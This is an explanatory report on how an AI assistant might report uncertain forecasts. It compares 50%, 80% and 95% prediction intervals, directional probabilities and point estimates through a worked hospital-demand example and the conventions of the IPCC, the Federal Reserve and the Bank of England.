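# Which confidence level an AI should use when it reports ranges to decision makers

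## What a range with a confidence level says

People ask AI assistants about quantities nobody knows yet, such as next month's sales or the number of beds a ward will need in January. An assistant can answer with a single number, a range, or the probability that the quantity will pass some threshold. If it gives a range, it also has to choose how often the range should contain the true value. A range meant to contain it 50% of the time is much narrower than one meant to contain it 95% of the time. Forecasters use both levels, and several in between.

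*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well language models forecast numbers, includes an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a question about the population of Montréal in 2027. The model took "Montréal" to mean the metropolitan area and estimated about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody had asked for a range, and Qin and Andriushchenko cite the answer as evidence that models produce prediction intervals without instruction. But they define a prediction interval as having a specified confidence level, and GPT-5.1 did not give one.

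A reader cannot tell how often a range described as "plausible" should miss the true figure. If "plausible" means 50%, the true figure should fall outside half of such ranges, but if it means 95%, it should fall outside only one in twenty. GPT-5.1 briefly explained each end of its range. The low figure matches the kind of decline that Quebec's statistics institute projects, and the high figure matches a continuation of recent growth. GPT-5.1 did not give a probability for either scenario.

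City Population's *Montréal (Canada)* reproduces Statistics Canada's estimate of 4,597,837 people in the metropolitan area in July 2025, so the population would have to shrink by about 78,000, or 1.7%, to fall below the range. MTL Blog's *Quebec's population is projected to drop for the next 3 years* (2026) reports that the institute now projects that the whole province will lose about 50,000 people between 2025 and 2029. A figure below 4.52 million therefore looks unlikely, but we still can't tell whether GPT-5.1 gave it a 2% chance or a 20% chance.

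Human institutions also leave out the confidence level. In November, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast 8,300 to 34,400 flu hospital admissions nationally for the week ending November 28 (*Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, 2026). The accompanying chart shades prediction intervals, but the sentence giving the range uses only the word "likely".

### One forecast, five answers

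Suppose a hospital must order doses of a medicine for next month and asks a model how many it will need. The model's forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on a mean of 1,000 doses with a standard deviation of 200. The standard deviation measures the curve's spread. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 800 and 1,200 doses. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* explains that, for a forecast one step ahead, this spread is almost the same as the spread of the forecasting method's errors on past data. A standard deviation of 200 therefore means that the method has usually been off by no more than roughly 200 doses.

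The distribution gives the model's probabilities for all possible levels of demand next month. Any shorter answer reports only part of it, and most use quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The 90% quantile of demand is 1,256 doses, so demand has a 10% chance of exceeding 1,256. The 50% quantile, or median, is 1,000.

An interval's confidence level is the probability that the speaker gives to the true value lying inside it. A central interval leaves the same probability outside at each end, so the central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. In general, a central interval at level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) gives the usual formula for a normal distribution, which is the forecast plus or minus a multiplier times the standard deviation of the forecast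 error. The multiplier is 0.674 for a 50% interval, 1.282 for 80% and 1.960 for 95%. The hospital's 80% interval is therefore 1,000 ± 1.282 × 200, or 744 to 1,256.

Instead of an interval, an assistant could give a point estimate, which is a single number, or a directional probability, which is the chance that the quantity rises, falls or passes a given threshold. A directional probability suits, for example, a hospital that has refrigerator space for 1,200 doses and wants to know whether that will be enough.

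| Format | Answer to the hospital | Width, in doses | Chance that demand exceeds the highest figure named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1,000 | none | 50% |
| 50% interval | 865 to 1,135 | 270 | 25% |
| 80% interval | 744 to 1,256 | 512 | 10% |
| 95% interval | 608 to 1,392 | 784 | 2.5% |
| Directional probability | 16% chance of demand above 1,200 | none | 16% |

All five answers come from the same curve. Hospital managers who are told "865 to 1,135" on Monday and "608 to 1,392" on Tuesday may well think something has gone wrong, since the range has nearly tripled in width. If the confidence levels are included, they can see that the underlying forecast hasn't changed. Comparing widths is informative only when the intervals have the same confidence level. In that case, a narrower interval is a stronger claim, and forecasters call this narrowness sharpness.

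If the hospital knows that the curve is normal, it can calculate every other row of the table from any of the three intervals. The midpoint of 744 to 1,256 is 1,000. Half the width is 256, and dividing that by 1.282, the multiplier for an 80% interval, gives the standard deviation of 200. Without the level, the hospital can't calculate the standard deviation. Read as a 50% interval, 744 to 1,256 implies a standard deviation of about 380 and a 30% chance that demand exceeds the 1,200 places in the hospital's refrigerator. Read as a 95% interval, it implies a standard deviation of about 131 and a 6% chance. The reader of the Montréal answer has the same problem.

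Forecasters who write for other forecasters avoid the problem by sending nearly the whole probability distribution. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths and hospitalizations in the United States. For each quantity, teams submitted a median and both ends of eleven central intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%, making 23 quantiles in all. CDC's documentation for flu forecasters shows the same kind of file, in which the 2.5%, 10% and 25% quantiles of one forecast are 38, 44 and 50 hospital admissions. These are the lower ends of its 95%, 80% and 50% intervals.

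A pharmacist placing an order does not want 23 numbers. An assistant that answers in a line or two has to leave out most of the probability curve, and arguments over whether to report a 50%, 80% or 95% range are about which part to keep.

Percentages on quantiles and percentages on intervals are easy to mix up. The 95% quantile of demand is 1,329 doses, so there is a 5% chance that demand will be higher. The top of the 95% interval is 1,392 doses, with only a 2.5% chance of higher demand, because the other 2.5% lies below the bottom of the interval. A hospital that asks for "the 95% figure" could get either number. Bracher and colleagues, discussing a forecast of hospital beds, define the "pessimistic scenario" as the 95% quantile, which is the top of a 90% interval.

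A level alone also doesn't determine an interval. Demand has an 80% chance of being between 744 and 1,256, but the same is true of the range from 671 to 1,207, and of all values up to 1,168. Only the first range is central, meaning that demand is as likely to fall below it as above it. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) cites the view that comparing intervals with the same level but unspecified quantiles is "difficult and perhaps unsolvable". From here on, "80% interval" means the central one.

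### Next month's demand and average demand

Statisticians usually use "95% confidence interval" for an interval around a fixed but unknown quantity, most often an average. Partly for this reason, Chatfield prefers the term "prediction interval" for future values. The two kinds of interval can be written the same way, with the same percentage, but one can be far wider than the other.

Suppose the hospital has three years of monthly records, with average demand of 1,000 doses and the usual standard deviation of 200. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 1,000 ± 1.96 × 200/√36, or about 935 to 1,065. That interval estimates the average fairly well, but next month's demand has only about a one in four chance of falling inside it. With thirty years of records and stable demand throughout,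 the confidence interval would shrink to about 980 to 1,020. The 95% interval for next month's demand would still be nearly 800 doses wide, because individual months would vary as much as before.

In medicine, a narrow confidence interval for a treatment's mean benefit can hide harm to individual patients. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a trial in which the mean benefit is 0.25, with confidence limits of ±0.01. This is overwhelming evidence that the treatment helps on average. But if individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.50 around that mean, the treatment harms 31% of the people who receive it, and a reader can't tell this from the confidence interval alone.

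Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments for *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* and found that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) examines how seeing 95% confidence intervals rather than 95% prediction intervals affects readers' beliefs about the size of an effect.

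The hospital is ordering for one month, so it needs the prediction interval. So does almost anyone who asks an assistant how large some future quantity will be, and in this report "interval" alone means an interval for that single value. An assistant trained on many scientific papers has seen many confidence intervals for averages and could easily give one of those instead. "Demand will be 935 to 1,065, with 95% confidence" is a bad answer if that range is for average demand, even if the calculation is correct.

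### Why one interval cannot show whether the level was right

If the hospital uses 1,300 doses next month, demand will have exceeded the 80% interval's upper limit of 1,256. That alone wouldn't show that the model was wrong, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five, and this may be one of those times. Demand of 1,100 doses would give the hospital equally little reason to conclude that the model was right.

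The percentage attached to an interval describes how often intervals made in the same way contain the true value. Once the outcome is known, a single interval either contains it or does not. Lee (2026) argues in *Confidence as Forecast* that the level is still the right number to attach to one interval while the true value is unknown. The argument concerns confidence intervals, but it extends easily to intervals for future values. Suppose someone must state the probability that an 80% interval contains the truth, and the reply is graded with a proper scoring rule (one under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score). The most common such rule squares the gap between the stated probability and what happens. Under that rule, always replying "100%" gives an expected penalty of 0.20, while always replying "80%" gives 0.16, the lowest of any fixed reply.

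Checking a confidence level requires many intervals. Coverage is the share of them that contain the true value. The intervals can all be for the same date. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, computes coverage on a single date as the proportion of locations whose interval contained the true value. A forecaster is calibrated when coverage matches the stated level at every level, so that about half of its 50% intervals and about 95% of its 95% intervals contain the true value. A forecaster is overconfident when coverage is lower than the stated level. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all eleven of their models were overconfident across 1,000 questions.

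Over a series of forecasts, a miss is more likely than many people expect. Chatfield points out that a company which forecasts each month of the coming year with a separate 95% interval has a much greater than 5% chance of at least one miss. If the months are independent, the chance is 46%. A manager who loses faith in a model at its first miss will therefore lose faith in a calibrated model within the year about half the time.

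An interval can also have the right coverage when one end is wrong. Over fifty months, calibrated 80% intervals should miss about ten times, with about five misses above the top and five below the bottom. If all ten misses are above the top, coverage is still 80%, but a hospital that orders the top figure every month, expecting a 10% chance of running short, runs short in 20% of months. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to software for scoring forecasts, therefore treats the coverage of each quantile as more informative than the coverage of the interval. The share of outcomes below the stated 90% quantile should be 90%, and in this example it is 80%.

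## The case for one standard level: 95%, 80% or 50%

There are good reasons for an assistant to use the same confidence level for every question. A hospital pharmacist who gets an 80% interval every month will see demand fall outside it two or three times a year, and after a couple of years will have a feel for how far to trust it. That experience helps much less if the level keeps changing. A fixed level also keeps the widths comparable from month to month. It makes the intervals easier to check too, because three years of them can go into one count of hits and misses.

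None of this favours a particular number. Pharmacists could get used to 73% intervals, but they would learn some levels faster than others. If the months are independent, a calibrated forecaster who gives a 95% interval each month will have no misses in more than half of all years. After a year, a pharmacist could have little idea whether the intervals were 95% or 99%. Demand falls outside a 50% interval about every other month, so the pharmacist would learn much sooner how often to expect a miss.

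### The case for 95%

People who want 95% intervals mostly want to avoid surprises. If a calibrated forecaster makes one independent forecast a month, the chance of a year without a miss is 54% with 95% intervals, 7% with 80% intervals and 1 in 4,096 with 50% intervals. If readers treat every miss as a failure, an assistant that gives 50% intervals will lose them within a few months, however good its forecasts are.

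A wide interval also includes the outcomes that do the most harm. Suppose the hospital treats the top of the range it gets as the worst case and orders that many doses. With the 50% interval, it orders 1,135 and runs short about three months a year. With the 95% interval, it orders 1,392 and runs short about once in forty months, but it also pays for many doses it doesn't use.

Some commenters on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals* defend wide intervals. One anonymous commenter wants intervals to work like lower and upper bounds, so that a scientist can ask what the most extreme possibilities would mean for a theory. The hospital could use its interval in the same way, because it ought to know what it would do if demand reached 1,392. Another commenter, Stephen Martin, would keep 95% for decisions and use 50% for description. Someone replying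 to Martin imagines a 95% chance that an expensive rocket will fail to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Nobody would cancel the launch for that reason. But the example counts against treating any level as a rule for action, 50% and 80% as much as 95%.

Another argument for 95% is that scientists already use it. A commenter named Shravan thinks that switching to another level would be "the last straw" for colleagues who are already shocked when a paper has no p-value. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. The two conventions are linked because a 95% interval usually leaves out zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, the customary cut-off for a "significant" result.

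That history gives the hospital no reason to use 95%, since nobody is testing whether next month's demand is zero. Simon Gates, who works in clinical research, comments that almost everybody in the field has little idea what a confidence interval means. He says they report 95% because it shows whether a result is significant and because statisticians told them to about twenty years ago. If he is right, readers recognize the number more than they understand it, and hospital managers who don't read scientific papers may not even recognize it. The fact that 95% ranges rarely miss is a much better argument for using them than familiarity.

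### The case for 50%

Gelman gives three reasons for preferring 50%, one of which is computational stability. Programs such as Stan approximate a probability distribution by drawing random values from it. With 1,000 draws, about 25 fall beyond each end of a 95% interval, compared with about 250 for a 50% interval. Rerunning the hospital's forecast this way would typically move the ends of the 95% interval by about 17 doses and the ends of the 50% interval by about 9. This is a minor problem, since four times as many draws would halve both figures.

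David Hogg raises a more serious version of this argument in the comments. He suggests that wider intervals depend more on the details of the model, and that more draws won't help if the model has the wrong shape. The hospital's curve is normal, but a curve with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, can have exactly the same 50% interval, 865 to 1,135. Its 95% interval would run from 439 to 1,561. The hospital's three years of records can do little to settle which curve is right, because they should include about two months outside 608 to 1,392 if the normal curve is correct and about four if the heavier-tailed one is. So a forecaster can be more confident about the ends of a 50% interval. But the hospital still faces whatever risk the tails contain, and a forecaster who reports only the 50% interval doesn't tell it about that risk.

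Gelman also finds 50% intervals easier to check, because half of them should contain the true value. Bob Carpenter, a Stan developer whom he quotes, used to check models with 95% intervals and never knew what to do if 4 cases out of 30 fell outside. A calibrated model would average 1.5 misses in 30 but would have four or more about 6% of the time, so four misses suggest miscalibration but don't prove it. Another commenter describes 50% as the point where a bet becomes worthwhile. Someone who gives a 50% interval should be equally happy to bet at even odds that the truth is inside or outside it. Most people can imagine that bet more easily than one at 19 to 1.

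Gelman's remaining reason is that people should get a sense of where a value will probably be, instead of "an unrealistic near-certainty". Carpenter likes this point and thinks people see 95% intervals as near-certain because of the 0.05 convention. A manager who hears "608 to 1,392" may well conclude that demand is certain to fall in that range, and may also find the answer barely useful.

But Carpenter also calls this reason "a two-edged sword", since readers may take a 50% interval for a 95% one out of habit. Carpenter gives no data on how many do. A manager who reads 865 to 1,135 as a 95% interval will infer a standard deviation of about 69 doses instead of 200, and will put the chance that demand exceeds the refrigerator's 1,200 places at about 0.2%, when it is 16%. A manager who makes the opposite mistake, and reads the 95% interval as a 50% one, will put that chance at about 37%. This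 second mistake leads the hospital to rent a refrigerator it may not need, while the first manager doesn't consider renting one.

### What people want from an estimate

Another argument for narrow ranges is that people who ask for an estimate want information as well as accuracy, as Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. A forecaster who expects inflation of "2% to 20%" next year will very likely be right, but the range is too wide to be useful. In an earlier experiment, Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", told them the correct answer was 159, and asked which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose 140 to 150, even though it excluded the correct answer.

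The 1997 paper is about the people who produce estimates. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight. The first group chose among scales of different coarseness (a year, a decade, a century and so on) and marked a range they would feel comfortable giving a friend. The second gave 95% confidence intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The first group's ranges contained the truth 55% of the time, the second's 43% and the third's 45%. The 95% confidence intervals were not significantly wider than the other groups' ranges.

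People seem to naturally choose ranges that contain the answer about 50% of the time. In the group that chose among scales, the hit rate stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest, which always contained the answer. If these people had given all their best guesses on the finest scale, they would have been right only 5% of the time. So they widened their ranges when they knew less, by roughly enough to keep the hit rate near half. If they had labelled those ranges "50%", they would have been close to calibrated.

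In the group that gave 95% intervals, the typical person needed to widen them by a factor of 17 for 95% of them to contain the truth, and even the best needed a factor of 5. If someone guessed that the United States has 200 to 260 million people, a range five times as wide would run from about 80 to 380 million, and one seventeen times as wide would start below zero. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading people's ranges as a guide to the likely size of the error instead. Wider ranges did go with larger errors, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.82, and the error was typically about as large as the range was wide.

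This is good evidence that people talk in roughly 50% ranges, but much weaker evidence that they should. The people judging the United Nations estimates already knew the answer and had nothing at stake. A hospital that planned around a narrow range could run out of medicine even if the range was nearly right. The judges were also comparing a near miss with a range too wide to be useful, and a 95% interval from someone who knows the subject doesn't have to be that wide. People whose 95% intervals contained the answer only 43% of the time were presumably overconfident as well as trying to be informative. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward an informative forecast immediately but can't judge its accuracy until later, which would tempt any forecaster to be too precise.

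### The case for 80%, and the joke about 89%

An 80% interval is a compromise, about a third narrower than the 95% interval and wrong less than half as often as the 50% one. Demand has a one in ten chance of being above the range and the same chance of being below it, which is fairly easy to picture. A hospital that ordered 1,256 doses, the top of the range, every month would run short about once a year.

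There is some evidence that people who use forecasts like an 80% range with a 10% chance on either side. *Completing the Forecast* (National Research Council, 2006), a report on uncertainty in weather and climate forecasts, says that many clients of a large private weather company preferred three groups of outcomes, with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, to a continuous probability curve. This is one company's account of its customers from two decades ago, and they were not choosing between 80% and some other level. Business forecasters often use 80% as well. One forecasting textbook usually gives 80% and 95% intervals, though it says any percentage would do.

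A better argument for 80% is that it can make overconfidence easier to detect. If a forecaster's distribution is normal but slightly too narrow, 80% intervals reveal the error with fewer cases than the other two levels. Checking 95% intervals would take about 14% more cases, and checking 50% intervals about 70% more. Gelman's check is the easiest to explain but not the most sensitive.

Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* uses 89% intervals. According to a commenter on Gelman's post, McElreath picks prime numbers to show how arbitrary these levels are, and probably also to annoy people who think 95% is magical. For the hospital, the 89% interval is 680 to 1,320, which differs from the 90% interval by only nine doses at each end. Using 89% is a good protest, because anyone who asks "why 89?" should also ask "why 95?". But an assistant that used it for everything would often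 have to explain why.

### What institutions publish

Large institutions haven't agreed on a level, and several use one that hardly anyone argues for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In 2021 it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Readers can look up the IPCC's definition of "likely", but they can't look up what the CDC means by its "likely" range of flu admissions.

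The US Congressional Budget Office has generally used ranges with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) includes charts with a band around its policymakers' median projection. The band extends above and below the median by the root mean squared error of past forecasts over 20 years, roughly the size of a typical miss. If errors are normally distributed, such a band contains the outcome about 68% of the time, and the Fed describes it as roughly 70%. This level follows from how forecasters measure their errors, so it is weak evidence of what readers need.

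The Fed publishes another kind of range that readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) covers projections from 18 policymakers, for which the Fed gives a median, a "central tendency" and a full range. The central tendency leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections, so it covers 12 of the 18, or two-thirds. It shows how far the policymakers' best guesses differ. Inflation does not necessarily have a two-thirds chance of falling within it. If all 18 expected inflation of 2.5%, the central tendency would shrink to a single number, even though inflation would be just as hard to predict.

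The Bank of England's fan charts have a dark central band that should contain the outcome 30% of the time, inside paler bands that bring the total to 90%. In a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. He also wanted to drop the fan charts, partly because the public paid them little attention, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. Economists who follow the Bank disagreed about dropping the charts. Aikman and Barwell (2026) list this advice among the main themes of economists' reactions, and King's College London describes "mixed feelings" in a collection of responses.

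In *Opening Remarks* (2025), the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, announced detailed scenarios in addition to the central projection. In April 2026, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, defended the older approach. He argued that scenarios can't supply a probability distribution and that the uncertainty remains whether or not the Bank draws a fan chart.

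The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for July 2026 had a central projection, fan charts and two scenarios. In the "adverse" scenario, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. Just over three months later, in the November issue, the Bank's main expectation was inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, which was above the adverse scenario's peak. The Bank had warned in July that inflation could go higher than that scenario, but it gave the scenario no probability, so nobody can say how surprising the change was.

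When a fan chart states its confidence level, readers can check whether outcomes fall inside the fan as often as they should. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the Bank of England's fans were relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for GDP growth. The stated level still depends on which past errors the Bank uses to set the width. In July it used its forecast errors since 2004 but left out the pandemic. If shocks of that size come back, the outcome will fall outside a "90%" fan more than 10% of the time.

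The hospital's forecast would look like this under each convention:

| Level | Where it appears | Range, in doses | Months outside, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Dark central band of the Bank of England's fan | 923 to 1,077 | 8.4 |
| 50% | Gelman's preference | 865 to 1,135 | 6 |
| About 67% | Congressional Budget Office; close to the IPCC's "likely" | 807 to 1,193 | 4 |
| 70% | Federal Reserve | 793 to 1,207 | 3.6 |
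| 80% | Weather clients in the National Research Council report | 744 to 1,256 | 2.4 |
| 90% | Whole fan of the Bank of England; the IPCC's "very likely" | 671 to 1,329 | 1.2 |
| 95% | Scientific convention | 608 to 1,392 | 0.6 |

### Giving two intervals at once

Jonathan Gilligan, another commenter on Gelman's post, asks whether there is any good reason not to report both a narrow and a wide interval, and he likes 66% with 95%. Epidemic forecasters often show 50% and 95% together, and the IPCC's likely and very likely ranges make a similar pair. The hospital's forecast would then read, "There is a 50% chance that demand will be between 865 and 1,135, and a 95% chance that it will be between 608 and 1,392."

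Reporting the 50% and 95% intervals together addresses several of the complaints about single intervals. The pharmacist can plan around the narrow range, and the wide one shows that demand could be far higher. Carpenter's worry also becomes much less serious, because it is hard to mistake a 50% interval for a 95% one when the real 95% interval is right next to it. Two intervals also give some information about the shape of the curve. The 95% interval is 2.9 times as wide as the 50% interval for any normal distribution, and 4.2 times as wide for the heavier-tailed curve described earlier. A pharmacist who sees only the 50% interval, 865 to 1,135, can't tell those two forecasts apart.

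The objection to reporting two ranges is that it doubles what people have to read. Each answer contains four numbers and two percentages, so a hospital that asks about twenty medicines gets eighty numbers. Busy readers will probably use one range and ignore the other, and they may choose whichever supports the order they already wanted to place. The National Research Council warns that extra information can delay or complicate action, with serious consequences when time is short and the stakes are high.

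This matters less on a chart than in a sentence. On a chart, a dark band inside a pale one takes up no more room than a single band, and readers can skip the four numbers. In prose, the writer has to spell out all four, and CDC's sentence about flu admissions gives only one range. Assistants mostly answer in sentences, so a pair of intervals makes more sense for a single important forecast, or for an answer that comes with a chart, than as the default for every numerical question.

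## The case for a probability or a single number instead of a range

An interval leaves readers to work out what it means for their decision, and sometimes an assistant could do this for them. Suppose the hospital's wards can give at most 1,200 doses a month. The hospital can open an overflow clinic for $10,000, but it must hire the staff before it knows the demand. If demand passes 1,200 and the clinic is closed, sending patients elsewhere costs $100,000. To decide whether to open the clinic, the manager mainly needs the chance that demand will pass 1,200, which is 16%.

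### Deciding with a probability

The National Research Council notes that many decisions based on weather forecasts are yes-or-no choices with some threshold for action, such as whether to send out snowplows. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains meteorologists' simple rule for these choices to customers of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Protection costs C whether or not the bad event happens, while going without it costs L only if the event happens. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper when C is less than p × L, which means when p is greater than C/L.

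For the hospital, C/L is 10,000/100,000, so it should open the clinic whenever the chance of passing 1,200 is above 10%. At 16%, keeping the clinic closed costs about $16,000 a month on average, about $6,000 more than opening it.

The 50% interval would probably lead the manager to the wrong decision. It stops at 1,135, which makes demand of 1,200 look implausible. The 95% interval includes 1,200, but it also includes 1,390, which demand has less than a 3% chance of passing. A manager who opened the clinic for any level of demand inside the 95% interval would often waste money.

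A probability also suits readers whose costs differ. If a second hospital has the same forecast but would pay $30,000 for its clinic, it should open the clinic only if the chance of demand passing 1,200 is at least 30%. The chance is 16%, so it should keep the clinic closed. A forecaster who said only "demand won't pass 1,200" would be right 84% of the time but would still mislead the first hospital every month.

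Palmer and Richardson found the same problem in real forecasts. They compared the European Centre's best single forecast with its ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions. The probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day in Europe in summer 2014, the ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often it usually rains that much.

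The rule minimizes average cost, which isn't always what people want. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with protection that costs a tenth of the loss. The warning system with the lowest average monthly loss gave false alarms on 8% of safe days, while the system that best limited losses in very bad months gave them on 23%.

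The hospital could face the same choice. If its clinic cost $20,000, the rule would keep it closed at a probability of 16%. Over a year of identical forecasts, keeping it closed would cost about $190,000 on average, compared with $240,000 for opening it every month. But if the months are independent, keeping it closed would also carry an 11% chance of losing $400,000 or more. A hospital that couldn't survive such a year might sensibly pay the extra $50,000. It would still need the probability, but it would open the clinic at a lower one than the rule requires.

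### Where one probability falls short

An assistant can give the right probability only if it knows which threshold matters, and someone who asks "How many doses will we need?" hasn't given one. The chance of needing more than 1,100 doses is 31% and the chance of needing more than 1,300 is 7%, so a small difference in capacity can change the decision. If a hospital that can handle 1,300 doses hears only that there is a 16% chance of needing more than 1,200, it knows that its own risk is at most 16%, but not whether that risk is above its 10% cut-off.

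The assistant could ask for the threshold, which takes one more message. That doesn't work for a published forecast, because its readers have different thresholds. Giving each reader the right probability would mean publishing the whole curve. When Palmer and Richardson average a forecast's value over all cost-loss ratios, and then over all thresholds, weighted by how often the weather reaches them, the result is a standard score for the entire probability distribution. A forecaster who doesn't know the readers therefore has to get the whole distribution right, and an interval conveys more of it than one probability does.

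A single probability also leaves out how far demand might go past the threshold. The heavier-tailed curve from the previous section gives a 17% chance of passing 1,200, almost the same as the normal curve's 16%. But its chance of passing 1,600 is 2.1%, about sixteen times the normal curve's 0.13%. The cost-loss rule treats both curves alike because it assumes a fixed loss of $100,000. If the hospital lost more with each extra patient, the heavier-tailed curve would give it a much stronger reason to prepare than the normal curve.

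Some decisions require choosing an amount rather than yes or no. The National Research Council's example is a farmer who uses a seasonal rain forecast to choose how densely to plant a crop. The hospital's order is similar, since the pharmacist can't work out how many doses to buy from a 16% chance of passing 1,200. The council also describes a survey for the US National Weather Service in which most customers wanted information about uncertainty but were significantly less interested in probabilities. People can also misread probabilities, as they do ranges.

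A probability is the best answer when the reader has named a threshold and a choice that depends on it, but it is a poor default for questions that begin with "how many".

### When a single number is enough

People who ask "how many" often want one number. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), a paper on comparing point forecasts, lists tradition, reporting requirements and ease of communication among the reasons such forecasts persist. The hospital's order form has one box for the quantity. A spreadsheet that adds up the cost of twenty medicines needs one figure for each. If the pharmacist is on the phone to a supplier, "about 1,000" is quicker to hear and use than an interval.

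A single number is also fine when every plausible value leads to the same action. Suppose the hospital sticks a label on each dose, and labels come in rolls of 2,500. One roll is enough whether demand is 600 or 1,400, so the reader doesn't need an interval.

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Charles Manski, an economist who has long criticized single-number forecasts, examines this argument by considering a planner who saves effort by treating one scenario as certain. Suppose outcomes score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the chosen scenario has probability α. In that scenario, the best action scores w₁ and the second best scores w₂. The best action is worth at least αw₁ overall, even if it scores 0 in every other scenario. Any other action is worth at most αw₂ + (1 − α), which it reaches by scoring 1 in every other scenario. The planner could therefore gain at most (1 − α) −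 α(w₁ − w₂) by thinking about the other scenarios.

If α is 90% and the two scores are 0.9 and 0.7, this comes to −0.08, so further thought can't improve the decision. If α is 60%, it comes to 0.28, more than a quarter of the scale. For the labels, the relevant scenario is "demand is below 2,500", which is practically certain. For the order of doses, a planner who assumes demand of exactly 1,000 relies on a scenario with a probability of about 0.2%.

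Manski also points out that people who treat one scenario as certain will never pay for more information or spread their risks. A hospital that plans for exactly 1,000 doses has no reason to pay a supplier to hold another 200 in reserve. The reserve could be the best option, but a manager who has seen only the number 1,000 may never ask about it.

Some readers insist on one number. In a story that Manski retells, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered him a range that ranges were for cattle. But in Önkal and Bolger's *Provider–user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats* (2004), business students rated point forecasts the least useful of four formats. According to the National Research Council, some transportation agencies prefer a single forecast because ice is so dangerous that they treat the roads if there is any chance of precipitation. But that is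 a reason to give them more than a single forecast, since a forecast of dry weather can hide a 10% chance of snow that they need to know about.

### Which number is the best one?

An assistant that gives one number has to choose which one. For the hospital's usual medicine, the mean, median and peak of the normal curve are all 1,000, so the choice seems easy. Many other quantities have lopsided curves, where these three values can differ. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that asking for "a forecast" of such quantities is not meaningful until someone says how they will penalize errors.

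Take a second medicine, for an illness with occasional outbreaks. Its median demand is also 1,000, but a long tail of bad months pulls the mean up to 1,133. (The curve is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of demand follows a normal curve, in this case with a standard deviation of 0.5.) The best single number depends on what the hospital wants to keep low on average:

| What the hospital wants to keep low | Best single number | Chance that demand exceeds it |
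|---|---|---|
| The miss as a percentage of actual demand | 779 | 69% |
| The miss in doses | 1,000 (median) | 50% |
| The square of the miss | 1,133 (mean) | 40% |
| The cost, if each dose short costs nine times as much as each dose left over | 1,898 (90% quantile) | 10% |

Each of the four numbers is the right answer to a different question, and the largest is more than twice the smallest, so mixing them up can be expensive. A finance officer who multiplies the median by twelve will budget for 12,000 doses a year, when the hospital should expect to use about 13,600. The officer needs the mean, because the expected total for a year is the sum of the monthly means. The pharmacist worried about running out needs a number closer to 1,898.

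Gneiting shows that the choice of penalty can badly distort a comparison between forecasters. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset with a long-run average of 1. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always forecast the correct mean for the next day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician was clearly the most skilled and had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. When Gneiting divided each absolute error by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average error.

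The statistician lost these contests because the mean was not the best forecast under those penalties. When the mean is 1, the best forecast is 0.455 if the penalty is the size of the error, and 2.366 if it is the error divided by the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who knew the penalty in advance and chose the number to suit it, won or tied under every penalty.

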